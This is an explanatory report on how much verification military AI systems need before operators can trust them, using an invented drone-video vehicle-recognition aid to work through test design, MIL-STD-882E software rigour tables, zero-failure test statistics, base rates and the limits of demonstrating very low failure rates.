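# How much verification military AI needs before operators can trust it, and how national risk tolerances differ

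## What verification and trust mean for military AI

Verification of military AI means gathering evidence about whether an AI system does what an armed force needs it to do. Armed forces use such systems to recognise objects in surveillance video, plan logistics, propose courses of action and steer uncrewed vehicles. Before anyone relies on the output, somebody has to decide that the evidence is sufficient. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, part of the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, puts that decision as a question: "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

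The phrase "justified confidence" comes from an international software standard, which holds that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence must be. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's directive for AI across the UK armed forces, similarly requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it. The Ministry chose not to supply a scale for this, and the officials who own the risk judge whether the evidence is adequate.

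### Why nobody can read a learned system's behaviour off its specification

Most software follows rules that a person wrote. A program that sounds a warning when an aircraft descends below 500 feet contains a line with that number in it. A reviewer can find the line, compare it with the requirement, and try the program at 499 and 501 feet. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats rule-based AI as "just software", which the usual software tests can check.

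In the most common form of machine learning, by contrast, developers collect many examples, label each with the correct answer, and run a training procedure that compares the system's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the system to reduce its errors. The system is a mathematical function, and training changes its numerical settings, called parameters. The function with its final settings is the model. An image-recognition model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and an individual parameter generally has no meaning that a reader could connect to trucks or tanks.

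The model still has a specification, which may require, for example, that it recognise 95% of military vehicles. But nobody wrote down the steps by which the model does this, so a reviewer cannot check them line by line against the requirement and has to test the model by running it.

Testing a learned model reveals less than the same amount of testing would reveal about an aircraft. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes gradually within its design limits for altitude, speed and weather, and physics predicts the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. With many learned models, a small change in the input can flip the output, and no theory predicts where this will happen. The Department of Defense warns that failures can occur anywhere inside the tested range, not only at its edges. For example, a model that recognises vehicles well from 1,000 metres and from 2,000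 metres may still fail from 1,500.

Armed forces accept this because they would often have no system otherwise. Nobody can write rules for recognising every vehicle under every camouflage net in every light. In its directive, the Ministry of Defence describes AI's ability to handle inputs too numerous and complex for traditional software as a key strength, and in the same passage warns of unpredictable and opaque behaviour.

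### An invented example

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical example to keep the terms distinct. A software aid scans drone video and marks each vehicle as military or civilian for an operator, who decides how to respond. The video shows 1,000 vehicles, 20 military and 980 civilian. The aid correctly marks 19 of the 20 military vehicles. Its false-alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly marks as military. Two allied states are considering the aid. Ally A accepts a false-alarm rate of 1%, while ally B accepts only 0.1%.

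| Out of 1,000 vehicles | At ally A's limit (1%) | At ally B's limit (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles that the aid finds | 19 | 19 |
| Military vehicles that it misses | 1 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles that it marks as military | about 10 | about 1 |
| Share of "military" marks that are wrong | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 20 |

Even a false-alarm rate of one per cent, ally A's limit, produces about ten false marks among 980 civilian vehicles, alongside nineteen true ones. The operator sees these 29 marks on a screen without seeing the false-alarm rate, and roughly a third of them are wrong. Testers use "recall" for the share of real military vehicles that the aid finds (here 95%) and "precision" for the share of its "military" marks that are correct (about 66% at ally A's limit and about 95% at ally B's).

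Accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the aid marks correctly, hides most of this. It is 98.9% at ally A's limit and 99.8% at ally B's, but a useless aid that marked every vehicle as civilian would still score 98%.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. A missed rocket launcher may lead to deaths on the operator's own side, while a false mark puts civilians in danger. Any single score that adds the two together gives each a weight, whether or not anyone chose the weights on purpose.

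### Verification, validation, and test and evaluation

In the narrow sense, verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it also does what its users need in real use. NASA's *Product Verification*, part of the agency's guidance for engineers, frames verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers verify a product by measuring it against the approved requirements under controlled conditions, and validate it against the plan for how people will use it by having typical users try it in realistic surroundings.

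Suppose the vehicle aid was required to find 95% of military vehicles in daylight video. Finding nineteen out of twenty meets that requirement, at least on this one set of vehicles. If the unit that receives the aid flies mostly at dusk, the aid has passed verification but may well fail validation. It could also fail in a less obvious way, by marking a military ambulance as military, as required, when the operator wants to know what the unit may lawfully attack. The law of war protects ambulances. Further checking against the same requirement would miss this problem because the requirement itself is at fault.

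Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense, which causes confusion. They divide their data into a training set, a validation set that guides adjustments during training, and a test set that they keep aside until the end. A high validation score therefore shows that the model did well on data that helped to shape it, but not whether it can handle dusk or ambulances.

"Verification" also has a broader sense, common in policy debates, that covers all evidence-gathering about a system, including validation. Anyone who asks how much verification military AI needs is using the word in this broader sense.

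Test and evaluation (T&E) supplies much of the evidence. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a National Academies study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes testing as collecting data, and evaluation as comparing expected with actual performance to inform a decision. T&E and verification can each happen without the other. A tester who measures 95% recall for a system whose requirements mention no recall figure has tested the system without verifying anything. An engineer can verify some requirements without a test, by inspecting a design or by calculation.

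The US military divides test and evaluation into two stages. Developmental testing checks technical specifications and contract terms, so it is mostly verification. In operational testing, representative military personnel use the system under conditions as close as possible to combat, which is more like validation. For aircraft, the first stage ends before the second begins. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI because a model needs monitoring, retraining and new checks after it is fielded.

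### Trustworthiness and trust

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), written for the American testing community, distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing being trusted, from trust, which is the user's state of mind. It defines trust as giving something power over part of one's goals in the belief that one could not have done better alone. In an operations room, operators show how much they trust an aid by how they use it. An operator who replays the video behind every mark has little trust in the aid, while one who passes the marks on without checking the video has a great deal.

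The National Academies committee recommended a definition of trustworthiness by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. Tate considers a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly. The last condition is the most demanding, because a system falls short if tired operators regularly misread its display, however good its model. Tests can therefore fully establish trustworthiness only if they include operators.

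Operators can distrust a system that deserves their trust. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study from the British defence institute RUSI, describes how parachute regiments lost confidence when the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes. The army then insisted that the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped restore the soldiers' confidence. The story rests on an interview with one retired colonel and does not involve AI, but it illustrates how trust in a machine can change without any change to the machine itself. The jump was weak evidence of reliability, because one safe landing cannot distinguish a machine that fails once in a hundred times from one that fails once in a million.

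The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. Balis and O'Neill also cite a 2021 press report about an experimental US Air Force targeting model. The model's confidence scores suggested it was right about 90% of the time, but the true figure was nearer 25%. An operator who believed the scores would have trusted an unreliable system.

Razin and Alexander argue for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness, rather than more trust for its own sake. They distinguish over-trust, which psychologists often discuss as automation bias, from under-trust, which wastes a tool that works. They also observe that vendors have an interest in maximizing trust, whether or not their product is trustworthy.

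### The four roles

Every case involves four roles, though one person may fill two of them in a small programme. The developer chooses the data, trains the model and knows most about it. The tester collects data on the model's behaviour and judges it against stated criteria. The accepting authority is the official who formally accepts the remaining risk and permits use; the Ministry of Defence calls such officials risk owners. The operator uses the model's output.

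Operators, developmental testers and accepting authorities need different things from the evidence. According to Razin and Alexander, an operator has to know what the system is for and when to expect it to work, but does not need most of the detail of how it works. A developmental tester needs much more of that detail, but rarely gets access to the code and parameters. The accepting authority, which often relies mainly on the tester's report, needs to know what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences.

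In practice, much of an operator's trust in a system is trust in the people who tested it. The National Academies committee writes that air force crews accept a new aircraft from a position of explicit trust, because test organisations have built up a record over seventy years and because crews expect the same people to find and fix whatever breaks. AI has no such record yet, so a crew that accepts a learned system because of the testers' reputation is relying on a record built with a different kind of machine.

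### Residual risk and risk tolerance

The usual terms for discussing risk come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has taken the steps it will take to reduce it.

Residual risk depends on how an aid is used and what safeguards surround it, as well as on its error rate, so it can change even when the error rate stays the same. If the operator uses the aid's marks only to choose which road to film next, ten false marks waste ten drone passes. If the marks feed a list of targets, ten false marks may get people killed. Requiring a second analyst to confirm each mark from other sources lowers that risk, by an amount that depends on how carefully the analyst checks.

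Risk tolerance is the readiness to bear a risk to achieve something. NIST does not prescribe a level and expects it to differ between organisations and change over time. People choose how much risk to tolerate, but they have to estimate the residual risk and can get it wrong.

Trust and risk tolerance are better treated separately, although Balis and O'Neill call risk tolerance "ultimately an expression of trust". A commander under rocket fire may switch on a defensive system he barely trusts because the rockets are the greater danger. One speaker told the National Academies committee that a capability may be so compelling that leaders will have to field it without full trust. Conversely, an official may fully trust a test report that puts a system's false-alarm rate at 0.5% and still refuse to approve the system because he considers that rate too high.

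The two allies are in that last position. Suppose both accept a test showing that the aid wrongly marks 0.5% of civilian vehicles, about five of the 980. Ally A approves it and ally B turns it down. They agree on every fact about the aid, so testing another thousand vehicles with the same result would change neither decision. Suppose instead that ally B's testers filmed in a different country and measured 2%. At that rate the aid would fail ally A's limit as well, and the allies would first have to find out which figure holds where they plan to fly. Experiment and statistics can do much to establish what the evidence shows about a system, but the people who answer for the consequences have to decide how much risk is acceptable given that evidence.

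## What makes one verification deeper than another

Verification is deeper when there is more evidence, when that evidence is more varied and more recent, when it covers a wider range of conditions, and when the testers are more independent of the developer. Testers have limited time and money, so improving one of these five dimensions often means giving up some of another.

Suppose the developer of the vehicle aid runs it on a million simulated drone videos, each showing one military vehicle under a camouflage net, and the aid finds 97% of the vehicles. A military test unit then flies fifty sorties over real vehicles under nets, and the aid finds the vehicle in 38 of them, or 76%. Chance could shift the developer's figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point and the test unit's by about twelve points either way. The gap is 21 points, so something other than chance must explain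 it. Perhaps the simulator draws nets flatter than real ones hang. Every simulated run would then contain the same error, and adding more runs would not correct it. The fifty sorties are therefore better evidence of whether the aid finds netted vehicles in the field.

Fifty real flights are much worse evidence about rare faults than a million simulated runs, provided the simulator reproduces the causes of those faults. A fault that occurs once in a thousand flights would probably not appear in fifty, but it would appear about a thousand times in the simulated runs. Which test campaign is deeper therefore depends on what the evidence has to show.

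Independent testers may have access to fewer kinds of evidence than the developer. In its 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense acknowledges that government testers sometimes cannot run the learned model on its own or look inside it. They then have to infer its weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole system, while the developer, who has an interest in favourable results, can examine everything. Recent evidence may also be scarce, because each time the developer retrains the model, the existing results describe an older version. A few tests of the current model may therefore be worth more than many tests of last year's.

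### What each kind of evidence can establish

The easiest evidence to obtain comes from held-out data, a test set of labelled examples, commonly 10% to 30% of the total, that developers set aside during training. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones, so the test distinguishes memorising from learning. It cannot detect gaps in the whole collection. If every video comes from summer flights over one province, the aid can score well on the held-out videos and still fail in snow. The Department of Defense therefore describes additional test sets that only outside testers use.

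Simulation lets testers try situations that are too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage, such as a flight through dense air defences. They can run thousands of cases and look for unusual combinations of conditions in which the system fails. But a learned model may react to details that the simulator's programmers left out because no human would notice them. Small errors in the timing of sensor signals can also change its behaviour. The guidebook favours running the system's actual software on its intended processors, because a simplified copy may not contain the same faults.

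A model that works well alone may fail once engineers connect it to a camera, a radio and a display. In integration tests, testers add components a few at a time to find such failures. They also check the safeguards around the model. One safeguard, runtime assurance, uses a monitor that switches to a simpler, more dependable program whenever an input seems unfamiliar or an output seems suspicious. Testers have to establish that the monitor detects these cases and switches in time, and that the simpler program can do the job. These tests don't show whether the assembled system helps its users.

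Testers need operators for that, because operators may overlook or misread even correct marks. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose advice the guidebook summarises, wants testers to find out whether operators can predict the system's behaviour, know its limits and cope with sudden increases in workload. It also wants operator training assessed on representative personnel, not engineers or hand-picked "golden" crews. A good outcome is not enough, because an operator can reach the right decision for a bad reason. Results from rested crews also may not hold for tired ones.

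Because a learned model can fail between two conditions that it handles well, adversarial testers search for failures, using each result to choose the next test instead of fixing all the conditions in advance. If the aid has trouble with a truck in a long shadow, the next video has a longer shadow. Testers may also act as the enemy, for example by tampering with training data. One confirmed failure proves that a fault exists, but finding none does not rule faults out. The number of failures also does not show how often they would happen in service, because testers chose the inputs for their difficulty.

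Formal proof can rule out a failure entirely, which testing almost never can. Engineers state a property in mathematical terms and use logic to determine whether it holds for every input in a defined range. They might prove that brightening a certain image by up to 2% never changes the aid's mark. But they cannot prove that the aid marks only military vehicles, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what a military vehicle looks like. The same methods apply to the conventional programs around the model, such as those that convert data between formats.

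Live trials test the actual system, with its sensors and crew, in real weather, so they can expose causes of failure that nobody thought to simulate. But they are scarce, and no test range can safely reproduce a war. Their results are also hard to interpret for learned models, because testers cannot repeat a trial exactly and tiny changes in the input can flip the output. If the system misses a truck on Tuesday and finds it on Wednesday, the cause may be a software repair or a slightly different angle of the sun.

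### How the US standard matches rigour to danger

Few programmes have the resources to gather every kind of evidence for every tool. Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves officials to judge how much evidence a given use warrants, whereas the US armed forces have tables for this in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Contracts can impose this standard on any military system. The current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is Change 1 to that text. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that Change 1 defines civilian harm and adds its mitigation to the examples of requirements that a programme must identify, but lists no change to the software tables.

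For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Severity has four levels. Catastrophic covers a death or a loss of at least $10 million, and critical covers permanent partial disability or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital. Marginal means lost working days, and negligible means less than that. For software, the Department of Defense considers the probability of failure "difficult at best" to determine, because each program is different and past failure rates from one do not apply to another. The standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has. Control and severity together give a criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

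| How much the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it acts, and nobody can reliably step in to prevent harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: it commands or informs, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
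| 4. Influential: it informs operators, who need not act to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum work, which the standard calls the level of rigour.

| Index | What the programme must analyse | Safety testing | Risk level if the programme skips the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In depth | High |
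| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In depth | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In depth | Medium |
| 4 | Nothing further | Yes | Low |
| 5 | Nothing | None | Not a safety matter |

A programme manager who has not completed the work must either pay for it or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk shown in the last column. Unexamined software with an index of 1 therefore counts as a High risk, even if it performs well.

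Under the standard, the Pentagon's acquisition rules determine who can accept a risk. In the 2015 edition of Instruction 5000.02, a service's top acquisition official accepted High risks, a program executive officer, who oversees several programmes, accepted Serious ones, and the programme manager accepted Medium and Low ones. The standard also requires a user representative at the same level as the accepting official to agree to every High or Serious risk. Acceptance and any required agreement must come before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

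When used as an adviser, the vehicle aid marks vehicles, and nobody may attack until an operator and a second analyst have each confirmed the mark from separate sources. When used as an autonomous selector, it sends its marks straight to a weapon, which fires before anyone can intervene.

| | Adviser | Autonomous selector |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result of a false mark | Civilian deaths (catastrophic) | Civilian deaths (catastrophic) |
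| Control category | 3 | 1 |
| Criticality index | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis due | Requirements, architecture, design | The same, plus code |
| Risk level if the programme skips the work | Serious | High |
| Who accepted that risk under the 2015 rules | Program executive officer | Service's top acquisition official |

The adviser stays in its category only while its safeguards are real. If the second analyst just watches the same video again, the two checks are not independent, and a cautious assessor would move the adviser up to category 2. For catastrophic harm, category 2 gives an index of 1, the same as for the autonomous selector. The selector's index would also stay at 1 if it had a human supervisor with time to stop it. A programme would have less work to do if it classified the adviser as "influential", but that category's definition covers "safety-related" information, a term that the standard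 elsewhere reserves for marginal or negligible harm.

The standard also ranks the remedies for a hazard, from most to least preferred: designing it out, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding engineered safeguards, adding warning devices, and using procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic or critical hazards, so an instruction to double-check every mark would not be an adequate safeguard by itself. A catastrophic hazard remains at least a Medium risk even when engineers consider it improbable, which generally means less than one chance in a million.

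Services may adapt the tables with approval. Rules that the U.S. Air Force (2026) issued in May for its test complex AEDC treat Serious software risks as High, so skipping the required work on the adviser would count as a High risk there. Even in their original form, the tables specify only which kinds of work a programme must do, not how many tests to run, over what range of conditions, how recently or by whom.

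### What the 2025 guidebook adds for machine learning

The required work differs between the two roles only in the analysis of code, which reveals little about a learned model because the training data largely determine its behaviour. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore starts its sequence of checks with the data. Testers check whether the labels are correct, whether the examples cover the mission, and whether anyone has tampered with the data. Developers should supply a "data card" that records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, and their known limits. Testers then examine the model, the complete system, and finally its performance in service.

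They also have to check what the developer trained the model to achieve. The guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical weapons detector whose developers are rewarded for catching every attack. They therefore penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms multiply, possibly until troops can no longer use the device.

Average performance and worst-case performance need separate tests. Conventional test designs tend to overestimate how predictable a learned model is, because they fill the gaps between test points with smooth curves. The guidebook therefore recommends placing test points closer together and over a wider range, and using adversarial searches to find the worst cases. It also advises programmes to keep their test teams and equipment after fielding, which they might otherwise disband, because a changing environment or a retrained model can make earlier results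 obsolete.

The Department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems. Evaluators have to use limited tests to infer how a system will behave in untested conditions, and even how untested versions of the model will behave. The guidebook gives them questions and methods for this but no passing scores. In February 2025 the Department had no official procedures for formally approving learned models or their data for a given use, although its own policy required such approval. The guidebook leaves fuller treatment of generative AI to a later edition.

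### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the US Air Force lacked a leader for AI testing with authority across the service. An operations commander had become its chief of AI testing in 2022, as a second job, but could not change how the rest of the service worked. Only the service's civilian secretary and military chiefs had that authority. The report recommended giving a general or senior civilian the power and money to make such changes. It cited an earlier success in which the Air Force put one general in charge of experimentation and gave her a dedicated staff.

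The committee also found that testers often did not know what to test against. A requirement for an aircraft might specify a range or speed that stays fixed for years. An AI model changes with each update, and its requirements change again when engineers build it into a larger system. Requirements that are too loose give testers nothing to measure, while narrow ones could lead the Air Force to discard a useful model for missing an irrelevant target. The committee favoured the approach of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI, whose staff searched existing military requirements for needs that commercial image-recognition software could meet rather than go through the slow process of writing new ones. This speeds up buying but helps testers less, because a requirement to process video faster sets no limit on false detections.

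The 2025 guidebook addresses many of the committee's questions about method. Other changes are less complete. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes an Army aviation safety office's efforts to adapt its risk assessments to AI. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a Pentagon working group identified 62 gaps in the safety standard and planned a new edition, subject to its superiors' approval. In May 2026, the Air Force's test complex was still applying Change 1 of the existing edition. That same month, a US House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Testers could use such reports to identify failures their tests had missed. None of these measures gives one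 Air Force official the authority that the committee wanted.

### Whether rigour measures safety or paperwork

An engineer could object that levels of rigour measure how much work a programme has done, not how safe its product is. The Department of Defense states in MIL-STD-882E that the software table is not an assessment of risk. The standard also does little to define specific remedies for each level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025). The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) provides more detailed guidance, but two programmes could still claim the same level of rigour after very different amounts of thought.

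Defenders of the ranking can reply that nobody can directly measure the rate of rare accidents before a system enters service, and that waiting for an accident record means waiting for deaths. Analysis can find some causes earlier. Before any test flight, for example, a reviewer who reads the vehicle aid's requirements may ask what happens to military ambulances. Under the ranking, the most dangerous functions also get the most effort, and a named official must sign for any work left undone. The Pentagon values that signature, and Hales reports that its working group rejected a commercial replacement for the standard partly because it did not require approval before people faced a hazard.

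The reply justifies using rigour to decide where to look, but completed work is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would probably have failed it. For example, two copies of the vehicle aid might run the same code, but one might have learned from data that wrongly labelled a common farm truck as military. Both would pass a code review. If the held-out data contained the same wrong labels, the faulty copy would also score well on them. Someone who knows the trucks would catch the error by checking the labels, and a single flight over a farm would also reveal it. An accepting authority can apply this test to every item in the file and give little weight to any that the faulty copy would also have passed.

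## How many tests a given error rate requires

One flight over a farm can reveal that the vehicle aid mistakes a common truck for a military one, but it is not enough to show that the aid's false-alarm rate is below 1%. Even an aid with a much higher rate gets most vehicles right. To support a claim about a rate, testers need a minimum number of independent tests, which they can calculate using elementary probability.

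Most trained models give the same output whenever they receive the same input, so the randomness in their errors comes from the input data. As the National Academies committee points out, the data that reach a fielded model vary with sensor noise, weather and faulty equipment. A false-alarm rate therefore describes a model together with the stream of vehicles in its input, and running the same video through the aid twice adds no evidence.

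### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the aid wrongly marks a civilian vehicle with probability p. If the results are independent, it handles n civilian vehicles in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An aid with an error rate of 1% would make no false marks in 100 such vehicles about 37% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

The run has to be so long that an aid at the limit would rarely complete it. If testers accept a probability α that luck will fool them, they need (1 − p)ⁿ to be no larger than α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

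n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Engineers often set α at 5% and call the result 95% confidence. For ally A's limit of 1%, ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) is −2.996/−0.01005, or just over 298, so ally A needs to test the system on 299 civilian vehicles without a single false mark. Ally B's limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Dividing three by the limit approximates these numbers well.

A 95% confidence level means that an aid with an error rate at or above the limit would pass at most one time in twenty. The probability that an aid that has passed is below the limit is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many of the aids tested are bad. Testers can also choose a different confidence level. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study that applies the same formula to self-driving cars, note that the car industry sometimes settles for 50% confidence in vehicle components. Ally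 A would need only 69 clean tests at that level, and 459 at 99%.

Allowing mistakes raises the number of tests required. If testers allow one false mark, they add the chance of exactly one, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none. For an error limit of 1%, the smallest n that keeps the sum within 5% is 473. Allowing two false marks raises it to 628. These figures hold only if the developer does not change the model. If the developer retrains it to remove an error, testers must restart the count from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only another long run without failure gives confidence that it did not.

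The zero-failure rule also rejects many good systems. An aid with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half of ally A's limit, would pass all 299 tests only about 22% of the time. To give such an aid an 80% chance of passing at the same confidence level, ally A would have to test about 1,950 vehicles and allow up to 12 false marks.

The invented video of 1,000 vehicles is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Even with no false marks, its 980 civilian vehicles could show only that the rate is below about 0.31%, which would satisfy ally A but not ally B. Five false marks among the 980 give a measured rate of 0.5%, but at 95% confidence they show only that the true rate is below about 1.07%. Ally A would need another 69 vehicles without a further error. The evidence on missed targets is weaker still, because the video contains only 20 military vehicles. Finding 19 of them is compatible with a true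 recall as low as 78%. To demonstrate 95% recall, testers would need 59 military vehicles and no misses, which at 20 per 1,000 would require filming about 3,000 vehicles.

### Ten conditions, and many frames of one truck

The error rate in snow can be much higher than 1% even when the overall rate is below 1%. Suppose ally A spreads its 299 tests evenly over ten conditions, such as snow, dust, dusk and nearby camouflage netting, and sees no false mark. Only about thirty of the vehicles stood in snow, so the tests show only that the rate there is below 9.5%. To show that the rate is below 1% in each condition, ally A needs 299 clean tests in each, or 2,990 altogether. Ally B needs 29,950 to meet its own limit in each condition.

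Those totals are still too low for anyone who wants to rely on all ten guarantees at once. An aid whose error rate was exactly at the limit in every condition would have a 5% chance of passing each condition's test and a 40% chance of passing at least one. The simplest correction is to divide α by ten, which raises the totals to 5,280 for ally A and 52,960 for ally B. Conditions can also occur together. If each of the ten can be present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, and separate guarantees for all of them would take ally A about 306,000 tests even without the correction. No programme does this, so testers have to use engineering judgement to choose the combinations that matter.

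A strong overall result can weaken quickly when analysts divide the data, as a study of driverless taxis shows. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo’s driverless taxis with human driving in the same places. Overall, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would report to the police. The results for individual cities ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall result cannot establish that the taxis crash less often than people in Austin, though the Austin figure is no reason to think they crash more often there.

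The zero-failure rule multiplies probabilities, which is valid only for independent tests, so frames from one video can't each count as a test. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 300 pictures of a truck in ten seconds, one more than the number of tests ally A needs. But all 300 show the same truck in the same light from nearly the same angle, so if the aid gets the first frame wrong, it will probably get the second wrong too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames, m, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ runs from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The 300 frames are equivalent to 1.1 independent tests if ρ is 0.9, and to about two if ρ is 0.5.

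Separate vehicles can also share a cause of error. The 299 trucks in one convoy are all observed on the same road, on the same afternoon and from the same flight altitude, and they may be the same model. A cautious tester would count flights or sites rather than vehicles, but flights are expensive. If each flight counts as one test, fifty flights without an error show only that the error rate is below 5.8%.

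### What happens when military vehicles are rare

The aid's precision, the share of its "military" marks that are correct, depends on the base rate, the share of all vehicles that really are military. With r for recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

With r = 0.95 and b = 0.02 from the invented example, the formula gives the same figures as before, 66% at ally A's limit and 95% at ally B's. The same aid gives very different results in other settings.

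| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct marks at a 1% false-alarm rate | Correct marks at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (a balanced test set) | 99% | 99.9% |
| 200 (near a front line) | 96% | 99.6% |
| 20 (the invented example) | 66% | 95% |
| 2 (a city far from the fighting) | 16% | 66% |

Developers often train and test models on similar numbers of military and civilian vehicles, because a model learns little about military vehicles from pictures of family cars. A model with 99% precision on such a test set could, without any change to the model, have only 16% precision in a distant city where military vehicles are much rarer. About five out of six vehicles it marked as military there would be civilian.

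The base rate therefore also affects how many tests a user should want. To keep 95% of marks correct with two military vehicles per 1,000, the aid would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, and demonstrating that takes roughly 30,000 tests without a false alarm. A state's limit on the false-alarm rate limits the share of wrong marks its operators will see only if the state also specifies where the aid will fly.

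### Where failures become too rare to count

Running thousands of tests is feasible, but weapons that act on their own may need far more. Suppose a fleet of drones uses the aid to select targets autonomously and encounters 100,000 civilian vehicles a day. If a state would accept no more than one wrong attack a year, the error rate per vehicle must be below about 3 in 100 million, and the zero-failure rule requires about 109 million independent tests.

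Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Critical equipment on civil airliners is limited to one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this limit would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, so the requirement is not absurdly strict. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. With one copy running continuously, engineers would wait on average more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

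Finding and repairing faults does not remove the limit, because testing reveals the most frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Kalra and Paddock found the same obstacle for driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour, day and night. If deaths did occur, estimating their rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to make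 the same comparison for injuries. The benchmark has changed little since 2013. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly, because the testing required depends on the number of decisions between failures rather than the number of hours. A flight controller takes in ten or more inputs a second, but a system that received one input a month, and that engineers could test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days of testing. An automatic shutdown system that acts once in several years might qualify, but a drone that judges thousands of vehicles a day would not. Someone also has to check each answer, and for a truck filmed from the air over enemy territory this can take far longer than the test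 itself.

### How practice has responded

Nobody has overturned the arithmetic. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and fast computers had raised it by making very long simulated tests affordable. Trust in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each simulated answer was correct.

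Safety standards have mostly emphasised good engineering practice over numerical measures of reliability, as the American tables of rigour do. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's defence laboratory, warns that standards will probably not require measurement because it is unlikely to be practical for every program. Engineers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. The alternative is to rely on elaborate analysis, but Strigini observed in a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that expensive analyses are often wrong when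 they predict that accidents will be extremely improbable.

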